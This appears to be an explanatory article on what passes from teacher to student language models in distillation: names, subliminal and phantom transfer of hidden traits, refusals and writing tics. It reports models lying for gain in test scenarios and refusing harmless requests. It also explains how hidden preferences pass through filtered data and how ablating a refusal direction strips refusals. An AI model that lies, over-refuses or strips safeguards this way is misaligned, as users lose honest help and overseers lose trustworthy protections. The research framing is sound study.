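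Among the post-trained students, only some Chinese models strongly took on the names Claude or Gemini. These models may have learned from Claude or Gemini before the experiment, or they may have had less training on their own names. The base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B changed much more than their post-trained versions did, which shows how much post-training can suppress the effect. The researchers are unsure whether susceptibility to a teacher's name is evidence of earlier distillation.

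The follow-up broadly reproduced the effect, and its results for nine teacher-student pairs correlated with the original ones at 0.825. One notable exception was a Qwen base model trained on GPT-4o's answers. It called itself GPT less often than when trained on human answers, by 25 points, whereas the first experiment had found an increase. A reversal that large suggests that a single training run can't establish the effect for a particular pair.

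### Subliminal learning

Claude's answers are still recognisable as Claude's after the names are removed. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters use a system prompt to tell the teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the experimenters discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

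The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When they tested the student with the same prompt, it named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers. Without the prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent for a model not trained on the lists. They also found no transfer when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on, and concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA.

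Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, they too found that training all the weights had almost no effect. The student chose cats 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect. A lab that trains on a very large number of answers therefore can't assume that avoiding LoRA makes it safe.

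Subliminal learning can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, even though the team had removed everything about letters and spelling. The teacher scored 95.2 per cent.

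### Why the starting point matters

In all of these examples, teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the two began as different models, for example when a Qwen model learned from GPT-4.1's numbers. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. An Nvidia Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as after training on an ordinary Qwen's answers. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 per cent, so it could learn the skill, but it did not learn it from Qwen's unrelated text.

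Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student now takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate η, the step changes its weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher, we take the dot product of the two changes:

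Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever Δ affects the outputs. If Δ increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will, to a first approximation, increase the student's preference for owls too, even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

If the student starts with different weights, it has a different matrix, and the result becomes η(JₛΔ)·(JₜΔ), with s for student and t for teacher, plus a term for how the two models' outputs already differed. The result can be positive or negative, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the models have different architectures, their weights don't correspond.

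*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues that illustrates the theorem's logic. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and it has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A second network with the same initial weights learns only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, but afterwards it recognises digits much better than chance.

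As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, the theorem covers only one training step from the shared starting point, whereas students in practice take thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student may recover less of the teacher's change once the teacher has moved far from that point. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher prompted to express a love of cats has the same weights as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this shift.

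Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental features of the weights, which another lab's model would not share, rather than on the meaning of the numbers. If meaning mattered, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and any model that had learned the saying could acquire the preference. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations and so weaken the transfer, but the preference shifted 1.9 times as much as it did without noise in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as much in a Llama model.

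Later work found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number-list experiments with small base models. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured the gain in the successful runs. Chance alone would seldom make more than about 4 per cent of runs succeed.

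| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

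Some of the signal can therefore cross between models, but most of it is lost. The strongest cases of transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between models with different origins through numbers. Most models in these experiments were small, and a preference for bears or elephants is much simpler than an assistant's character.

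Subliminal learning through unrelated text is therefore unlikely to pass a noticeable trait between rival labs that pretrain their own models. It is more of a concern when two companies build on the same open model. If one distils the other's Qwen-based assistant into its own Qwen-based model, traits could pass through answers unrelated to those traits.

### Traits that cross model families

Ordinary prose can carry a hidden preference between unrelated models much better than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a liking for a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had them give short answers to general requests from the Alpaca dataset. The team removed answers that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it, then trained models from other families on the rest. When asked about their favourites, many of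 these models named the teacher's favourite.

The size of the effect was hard to predict. After training on text from a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96 per cent of its answers, Llama 3.1 in 74 per cent and the newer Gemma 4 in 6 per cent. With a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Qwen's figure was 12 per cent. The same students never gave these answers after training on text from a neutral teacher.

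Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, as in the proposed explanation for the transfer of names. The preference transferred much better through requests that left the teacher free to choose its words than through requests with a narrow range of correct answers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier report on the same effect, found that training on pro-Stalin data could produce a love of Lenin instead. A student that calls itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet after learning from Sonnet 4 makes a similar mistake. In both cases the text seems to direct the student to a general area of its knowledge, and the student produces a prominent name from that area.

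It is less clear how hidden the preference was. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* distinguishes signals that a person could find by reading the text from those that only a model can pick up. The preference in phantom transfer seems mostly of the first kind. Feng and colleagues report that, in later investigations, people and AI judges could often identify the preference from the filtered answers. Two answers from the pro-UK teacher that got through the team's first filter show how subtle the clues can be. One expresses sympathy with "Oh, love, how dreadful", and the other lists "Bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. A stricter filter caught both, but removing the answers it flagged did little to reduce the transfer.

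A teacher can even influence a student without writing any of its training text. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts with pairs of existing answers, one rated better than the other. It selects the pairs in which a system prompt such as "You really love owls" most increases the teacher's preference for the better-rated answer. A student trained on those pairs comes to like owls, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that such traits also transfer to different student models. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader could have passed on traits in a similar way. But the experiments selected data specifically to pass on a trait, and ordinary grading might have a much weaker effect.

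### What removing names can prevent

Removing a teacher's name from its text is still worthwhile, since a few hundred examples containing the name can be enough to teach it to a model. Without such examples, a student can take on the name only if it already associates that name with something in the teacher's text, and it will probably get the version wrong. A model that gives the exact version of a recent teacher is therefore more likely to have seen that name in its training data, although the name could also have come from recent web pages.

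Name filters can't remove the association, because it was in the student before the lab collected any answers. Rewriting the answers may help, depending on what it changes. Turning Claude's answers into caveman speech nearly eliminated the name in two students, but few labs would want to train an assistant on the result. Ordinary paraphrasing keeps the answers useful but seems to do less. After Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer from the teacher that liked Reagan, GPT-4.1 still named him in 60 per cent of its answers, compared with 80 per cent when they instead removed a random tenth of the data.

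Teaching the student its own name probably takes less work and is more reliable. The resistance of the Nemotron models and the gap between base and post-trained versions of Qwen and Gemma suggest that this works, although the experiment didn't vary the amount of this training. A lab can do it by replacing the teacher's name with the student's in the collected conversations, as the commenter suggested, which turns unwanted examples into useful ones.

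A model that falsely calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from a dataset that never mentioned Claude, so the claim doesn't show that its developers were careless about removing names. It also doesn't show that they used many of Claude's answers, since 1,000 were enough for OLMo. Still, frequent claims to be Claude are better evidence of training on Claude's text than claims to be GPT are of training on GPT's, because OLMo claimed to be GPT nearly half the time after training only on human-written answers.

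## Do refusals and values spread along with the wording?

A student model can learn how its teacher phrases a refusal without learning which requests the teacher refuses. Suppose the teacher responds to a request for help with malware by saying, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A student could pick up that wording from a handful of examples. Declining to help with malware is a separate choice, which the student could make in quite different words. The teacher may also have values behind the choice, meaning tendencies that hold in situations its training never covered, such as staying honest when lying would be to its advantage. People often take copied wording as a sign that the student has also picked up the choice and the values.

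### The chatbot that cited OpenAI's policy

In December 2023, users of Grok, xAI's new chatbot, noticed that it sometimes answered as if OpenAI had made it. According to Daily Dot (2023), Grok declined a request to modify malware because it "goes against OpenAI's use case policy". Another user asked how to report a poor answer, and Grok gave OpenAI's support address. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had picked some up by accident while training on web data. He called the problem very rare and said that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

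Not everyone accepted this. In Ars Technica's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023), Jax Winterbourne, who had posted the malware refusal, replies that it happened quite often with requests for code. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that xAI had tuned Grok on datasets containing ChatGPT's answers. Šekrst's counts make this plausible, since "as an AI language model" was thousands of times more common in one set of post-training dialogues than in the pretraining corpus Dolma. The Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in court in April 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to train its models. TechRound quotes his answer as "partly". He doesn't appear to have specified which models, so Babuschkin's account of the first Grok may still be right.

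Grok had learned OpenAI's wording. It's much less clear that it had also learned from OpenAI what to refuse, because nearly every assistant declines to write malware. Some users complained that Grok's political answers leaned left, although xAI had promised a "non-woke" chatbot. ChatGPT's text could have contributed to that lean, but so could ordinary web text.

### Refusals before post-training

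Babuschkin's explanation assumes that a model can learn to refuse from web text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether base models refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them, and counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48 per cent of the requests on average, and the chat models 90 per cent. Two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, often refused in words much like a chatbot's.

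Both of those models came out after ChatGPT, so they could have learned the phrases from its answers on the web. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web pages collected before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and in some it claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Vicuna, the chat model made by training it further on ChatGPT conversations, gave long moral explanations instead. Another test, reported in the comments on the post, used Pythia, whose training text contains no instance of "as an AI language model". Pythia refused 13 per cent of harmful requests, but all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant.

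A model can therefore learn to decline from text that people wrote, where "Sorry, I can't help with that" is an ordinary reply. Later models may have learned how to word their refusals from ChatGPT's text. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the request, which could explain some of the difference in wording.

Kissane and colleagues also averaged the models' internal activity over 32 harmful requests and over 32 harmless ones, and called the difference between the averages the refusal direction. They removed this direction by replacing the activity c at a given point with c − (c · r)r, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. This nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of Gemma and Qwen. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activity made the base model refuse more. For these two models, post-training seems to have strengthened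 a tendency to refuse that had already formed in pretraining. Removing the direction did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing, so its refusals may work differently.

A base model that refuses like a chatbot may have learned to do so from its own developer's choices, not only from the open web. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text for Qwen 2, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which would leave fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. Some developers add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a set of invented dialogues for pretraining in which an assistant politely declines harmful requests and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model pretrained in this way, also refused harmless requests to write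 about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design a nappy advertisement.

### Refusal phrases across labs

There is little direct evidence that refusal phrases pass between labs. Nobody seems to have traced a phrase from one lab's model through a web corpus into another lab's model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled students check whether they keep the teacher's skills, but not whether they inherit its safety behaviour.

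The best recent measurements compare finished models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from six developers on the same 200 harmful requests. The models refused 77 per cent of them. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4 per cent.

Two rivals thus dropped the same phrase within about two years. One may have learned this from the other, or both may have reached the same view of how a good refusal sounds. Their refusals differed in other ways. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, whereas Claude 3 Opus, from the same year, already tended to criticise the request. Even models from one developer can differ in how often they apologise. Qwen3-32B did so in 61 per cent of its refusals and Qwen3-8B in 14 per cent. A shared apology, or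 a shared lack of one, is therefore poor evidence that one lab's model was trained on another's outputs.

### Which requests a student refuses

DeepSeek-R1 offers a cleaner test because it avoids subjects that most American models will discuss. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful, on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. R1 usually recited a positive official line about China and refused outright in only 2.7 per cent of cases. The researchers then put the same questions to six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with about 800,000 samples. These models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the questions.

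A model can learn censorship from a few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. With ten, it censored 82 per cent of the questions. When the team replaced each of those ten answers with the same refusal sentence, the figure rose to 98.5 per cent, so stock wording can be an efficient way to teach a model to refuse. The model also began to censor other sensitive subjects.

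The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained very few censored answers, though a few seem to have got through. When asked about Tiananmen Square and "virtual citizen credits", one student called itself DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning and then refused to answer, which suggests that it had learned the name and the refusal from the same kind of example. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) also found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek-R1-70B, apparently the largest of these students. That audit was designed to find forbidden subjects, so it could find some even in a model that refuses very few questions overall.

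Distillation can also remove refusals that a student already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took small, safety-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using only harmless instructions. Afterwards, the small Llama model complied with 40 per cent of the harmful requests in one test, up from 12 per cent, and Qwen with 31 per cent, up from 18. On another test, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 16 to 51 per cent.

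The teacher's text was probably not the main cause for Gemma, because training it on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, raised its figure to 53 per cent. Formatting also had a large effect. When the team left out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, Gemma rose only to 19 per cent and Qwen hardly changed, although Llama still rose to 30 per cent. A lab could therefore weaken a student's refusals through a formatting choice unrelated to what the teacher wrote.

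Other student models became more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52 per cent for ordinary assistant models. The distilled models also leaked less private information, but they rarely declined to answer questions about events after their training data ended.

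Developers who distil safety on purpose have more, but not complete, control. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a student that learned safety behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly every harmless request, without picking up the teacher's excessive refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's safety reasoning varied in how safe they became, and that a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

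### Telling a model that it is Claude

Refusals can be learned one subject at a time, so they are weak evidence of whether a student has taken on its teacher's character. An experiment from July 2026 therefore tested whether adding a single line, such as "You are Claude", to models' system prompts changed anything besides the name.

The researchers tested three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and Z.ai's GLM 5.2) and four American ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). Under each assigned identity, they asked the model its name, asked it six politically sensitive questions about China, and ran five scenarios in which it could gain by lying. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with nearly all of its verdicts on censorship and deception.

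Most models took a new name easily. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and foreign name, the model gave the assigned name at least 90 per cent of the time. K3, however, accepted "Claude" in only five of ten answers. Some models also changed their stated knowledge cutoff to suit the new name.

**Censorship.** GLM gave uncensored answers to the questions about China 17 per cent of the time with no system prompt, and 85 per cent of the time when told it was Claude. Claude's name was not essential, since telling GLM that a Western lab had developed it produced uncensored answers 62 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a lab in Beijing. GLM's answers seem to depend on where it is told its developer is based. The results also show that GLM could still give uncensored answers but tended not to under its own name.

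Qwen recited official positions every time, under every identity. The Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95 per cent of the time, even under the GLM or DeepSeek identity. K3's result is hard to interpret because Moonshot's API rejected 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model. K3 recited official positions in response to the other eight, which were all about Xinjiang.

**Deception.** GLM lied less often when the system prompt called it Claude, but calling it a generic assistant reduced lying at least as much. In one of the five scenarios tested, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a 50-page document that it never received, and adds that only candidates who say yes will get the job. Across the five scenarios, GLM lied in up to 69 per cent of its answers with no system prompt and in 22 per cent when called Claude. A system prompt that contained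 only the date cut the rate to 43 per cent, which accounts for 26 points of that 47-point drop. Prompts that called the model a helpful assistant, ChatGPT or GLM brought the rate down to between 20 and 40 per cent.

Any hint that GLM was in real use seems to have made it more honest, and any assistant role made it more honest still. In the scenario with the plainest lie, every assistant identity reduced GLM's lying from 88 per cent to zero. Llama and Gemma, by contrast, lied somewhat more when given Claude's identity. The researchers suggest that these two may have taken the assigned identity as a cue to play along. K3 lied in about 1 per cent of its answers with or without Claude's name, so the name could hardly have made it more honest.

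The researchers also counted a few expressions in the answers to the deception scenarios, including "with you" prefaces such as "I want to be direct with you".

| Share of answers containing | "with you" preface | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM, no prompt | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
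| K3, no prompt | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| K3 as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When GLM answered as Claude, it used the "with you" preface and "genuinely" much more often, as Sonnet does. It also used "I appreciate" and em dashes far more often, though Sonnet almost never used either in these tests. The researchers think GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. It might also have learned from older Claude models, which the experiment didn't include. The researchers chose the expressions by hand. They give no style figures for GLM as ChatGPT or as a generic assistant, so it's unclear how much of the change is specific to Claude.

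K3's style barely changed. The researchers infer that it has no separate Claude character for the name to trigger, and that anything it learned from Claude became part of its normal style. But that style is not especially close to Claude's. K3 used the "with you" preface about an eighth as often as Sonnet, and em dashes about as often as GPT-5.2. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet on seven of eight measures, but GLM matched Sonnet almost as well, so these questionnaires may mostly detect whether a model is a well-behaved assistant.

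Training a model into calling itself Claude does not necessarily change its politics. In the name-transfer experiment, a Qwen model often called itself Claude after training on 1,000 everyday answers from Sonnet 4. As a small test of its politics, the researchers asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island, whereas Sonnet 4 hedged every time and described Taiwan's status as "complex and contested". Across all 20 questions, Qwen asserted official Chinese positions far more often than Sonnet 4 did.

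However, those 1,000 answers dealt with everyday requests, so Qwen had little chance to learn Claude's view of Taiwan. The result for R1's censored answers suggests that a few dozen examples on the subject might have been enough to change Qwen's position. A lab can also choose the position it wants a student model to learn. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. A student trained on that text could pick up Claude's phrasing along with a political caution that Claude does not normally show.

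### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original models' protections, so abilities useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks would spread without them. It gives no test results, but there are good reasons to expect this. The campaigns it describes mostly collected examples of coding, reasoning and tool use, which would include few refusals. R1's students show how thoroughly a large dataset can leave out a teacher's refusals, and Budathoki and colleagues show that training on harmless data can weaken a student's existing refusals.

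Some safeguards are outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that blocks requests, the model's own refusals, and a filter that checks finished answers. In a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the requests that were stopped. A rival that collects Claude's answers cannot copy the classifier, but it can build its own safeguard, as Moonshot did with its filter on Chinese politics.

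K3 looks like a counterexample. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, yet in the July experiment K3 almost never lied and refused 87 to 100 per cent of requests that crossed a moral boundary. A model can therefore be cautious even if its developer distilled a rival, but these scores are not evidence that K3's caution came from Claude. GPT-5.2 behaved much the same way, and Moonshot could have trained K3 to be careful without Claude's help. The experiment also used short fictional scenarios, and a model that behaves well in those could still help with weapons or hacking, which is what worries Anthropic.

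Anthropic's reasoning shows that a lab cannot count on getting the teacher model's safeguards along with its skills. It does not support Anthropic's broader claim that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", because whether a particular model has them depends on what its developer did after distillation. Measuring how much K3 inherited would require testing it on dangerous requests before and after Moonshot's own safety training, and only Moonshot is likely to have the earlier version.

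### Shared refusals and shared failures

If several labs' models learn what to refuse from the same text, they may fail on the same requests. This matters most when a company uses one lab's model to check another's. Suppose each model misses 5 per cent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both models miss only 0.25 per cent of those requests, but if they miss exactly the same requests, the figure is 5 per cent and the second model adds no protection.

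There is little evidence on how far refusals and values spread between labs. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of needless refusals, compared the requests that several models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 per cent of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 per cent of those that Claude refused. The overlaps for Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 were above 80 per cent. The study is about requests that models should answer, so much of this overlap is probably shared mistakes.

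But these percentages don't show how much the overlap exceeds chance. If Claude refused 60 per cent of all the requests in the test, by chance alone it would refuse about 60 per cent of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and 67 per cent would be only slightly more. Some harmless requests also sound more alarming than others, and any cautious model would wrongly refuse them, whether or not it had learned from a rival. And two models that refuse the same harmless requests don't necessarily fail to refuse the same harmful ones.

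Models from different labs still differ widely in whether they comply with some harmful requests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things like joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A GPT or Claude model could catch many of Gemini's failures, at least on this subject.

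Models can also fail on the same requests when none has learned from another, because labs give their raters similar guidance. Li, Wang and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm criticised the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. That figure is an average over models from six developers, and the behaviour could come from shared training text or from similar safety training. Anyone who wants a second model as a safety check would do better to measure how often both models fail on the same requests than to assume that models from different developers make different mistakes.

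## Do writing habits spread between labs, and how is that measured?

Researchers have far more writing habits than refusals to compare, because every answer contains some of a model's habits and most contain no refusal. A stylistic tic is a word, phrase, punctuation mark or layout that a model uses far more than people do in comparable writing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, add that a tic has little to do with what the passage needs to communicate. A medical answer that keeps repeating "dosage", for example, doesn't have a tic. They recommend comparing a model's prose with human text written for a similar purpose and audience.

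The best-known example is "delve". In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms associated with language models. The table shows the share of articles that contained each of three of these terms.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
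| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

All three words took off in the year after ChatGPT's release, but only "underscores" was still rising in 2025. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million papers, without starting from a list of suspect words, and found similar patterns. After 2022, 796 words surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen". They think "delve" fell because developers updated their models and the public learned to recognise the word. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that words well known as typical of models began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024. All of these counts come from published papers, so they can't show whether "delve" declined because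 models stopped writing it or because authors learned to delete it.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted the em dashes in essays of about 1,000 words that twelve models wrote on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o used 4.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, the later GPT-4.1 used 10.6, and the still later GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so GPT-4.1's rate was above the human average but within the human range.

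Post-training seems to have a large effect on em dash use. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version produced none. Instructions can also affect it. When Freeburg asked for plain prose without headings, bullet points or bold text, Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 9.1. Because developers can reduce the habit from one model to the next, it is a poor long-term marker of where a model's training text came from.

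### Over-use ratios

The simplest measurement divides how often a model uses a phrase by how often people do. For a phrase p, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, define the ratio as

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

where f is the phrase's frequency in each body of text. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", which is what remains of the full phrase after removing common words, was 1,192 times as frequent. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do.

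The largest ratios can be misleading. People hardly ever write "Elara", so the human frequency is close to zero, and a small change in it would change the ratio enormously. Another problem is that the models were writing fiction, but the baseline for single words was a general database of word frequencies. Gemma used "stammered" 2,043 times as often as it appears in the database, but human novelists would also score high on that word. The comparison for longer phrases is fairer because its baseline came from amateur stories on Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg.

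### Can a classifier tell which model wrote a text?

An over-use ratio measures one phrase at a time, but a classifier can use the whole text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on 10,000 answers from each model to identify which model wrote an answer. On 1,000 new answers from each, it was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

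The team altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set to find out which features of the answers identified the models.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and layout removed | 95.1% |
| Punctuation and layout removed, words in random order | 88.9% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
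| Layout kept, all words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

The classifier did well even without word order, so much of the signal is in the choice of words. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But these English phrases can't explain why the classifier also worked on answers translated into Chinese. The models' answers must also differ in content or level of detail. The team retrained the classifier each time, so although the results show that traces of the model survive translation, a classifier trained on English answers might not recognise them in Chinese.

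Models that share much of their training are harder to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was 59.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

Sun and colleagues also tested directly whether a student model picks up its teacher's style. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling their answers apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these two students apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

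This is strong evidence that style can pass between models from different labs. In these experiments, however, each student's post-training consisted only of another model's text. The resemblance may be much weaker if a lab mixes such text with its own data and then trains the model on human preferences.

### Distances and family trees

Over-use ratios can also show how far apart two models are. In this invented example, three models each write 100,000 words, with the following results.

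| Phrase | People, uses per million words | Model A, uses in 100,000 words | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve into" | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| "a testament to" | 20 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Model A uses "delve into" 30 times in 100,000 words, or 300 times per million, so its over-use ratio is 300/10 = 30. Doing the same for the other phrases gives each model a list of three ratios:

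A = (30, 5, 2), B = (20, 6, 2), C = (2, 5, 30)

One common measure of similarity, S, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both lists. For A and B this gives

S = (30·20 + 5·6 + 2·2) / (√929 · √440) = 634 / 639.3 ≈ 0.992

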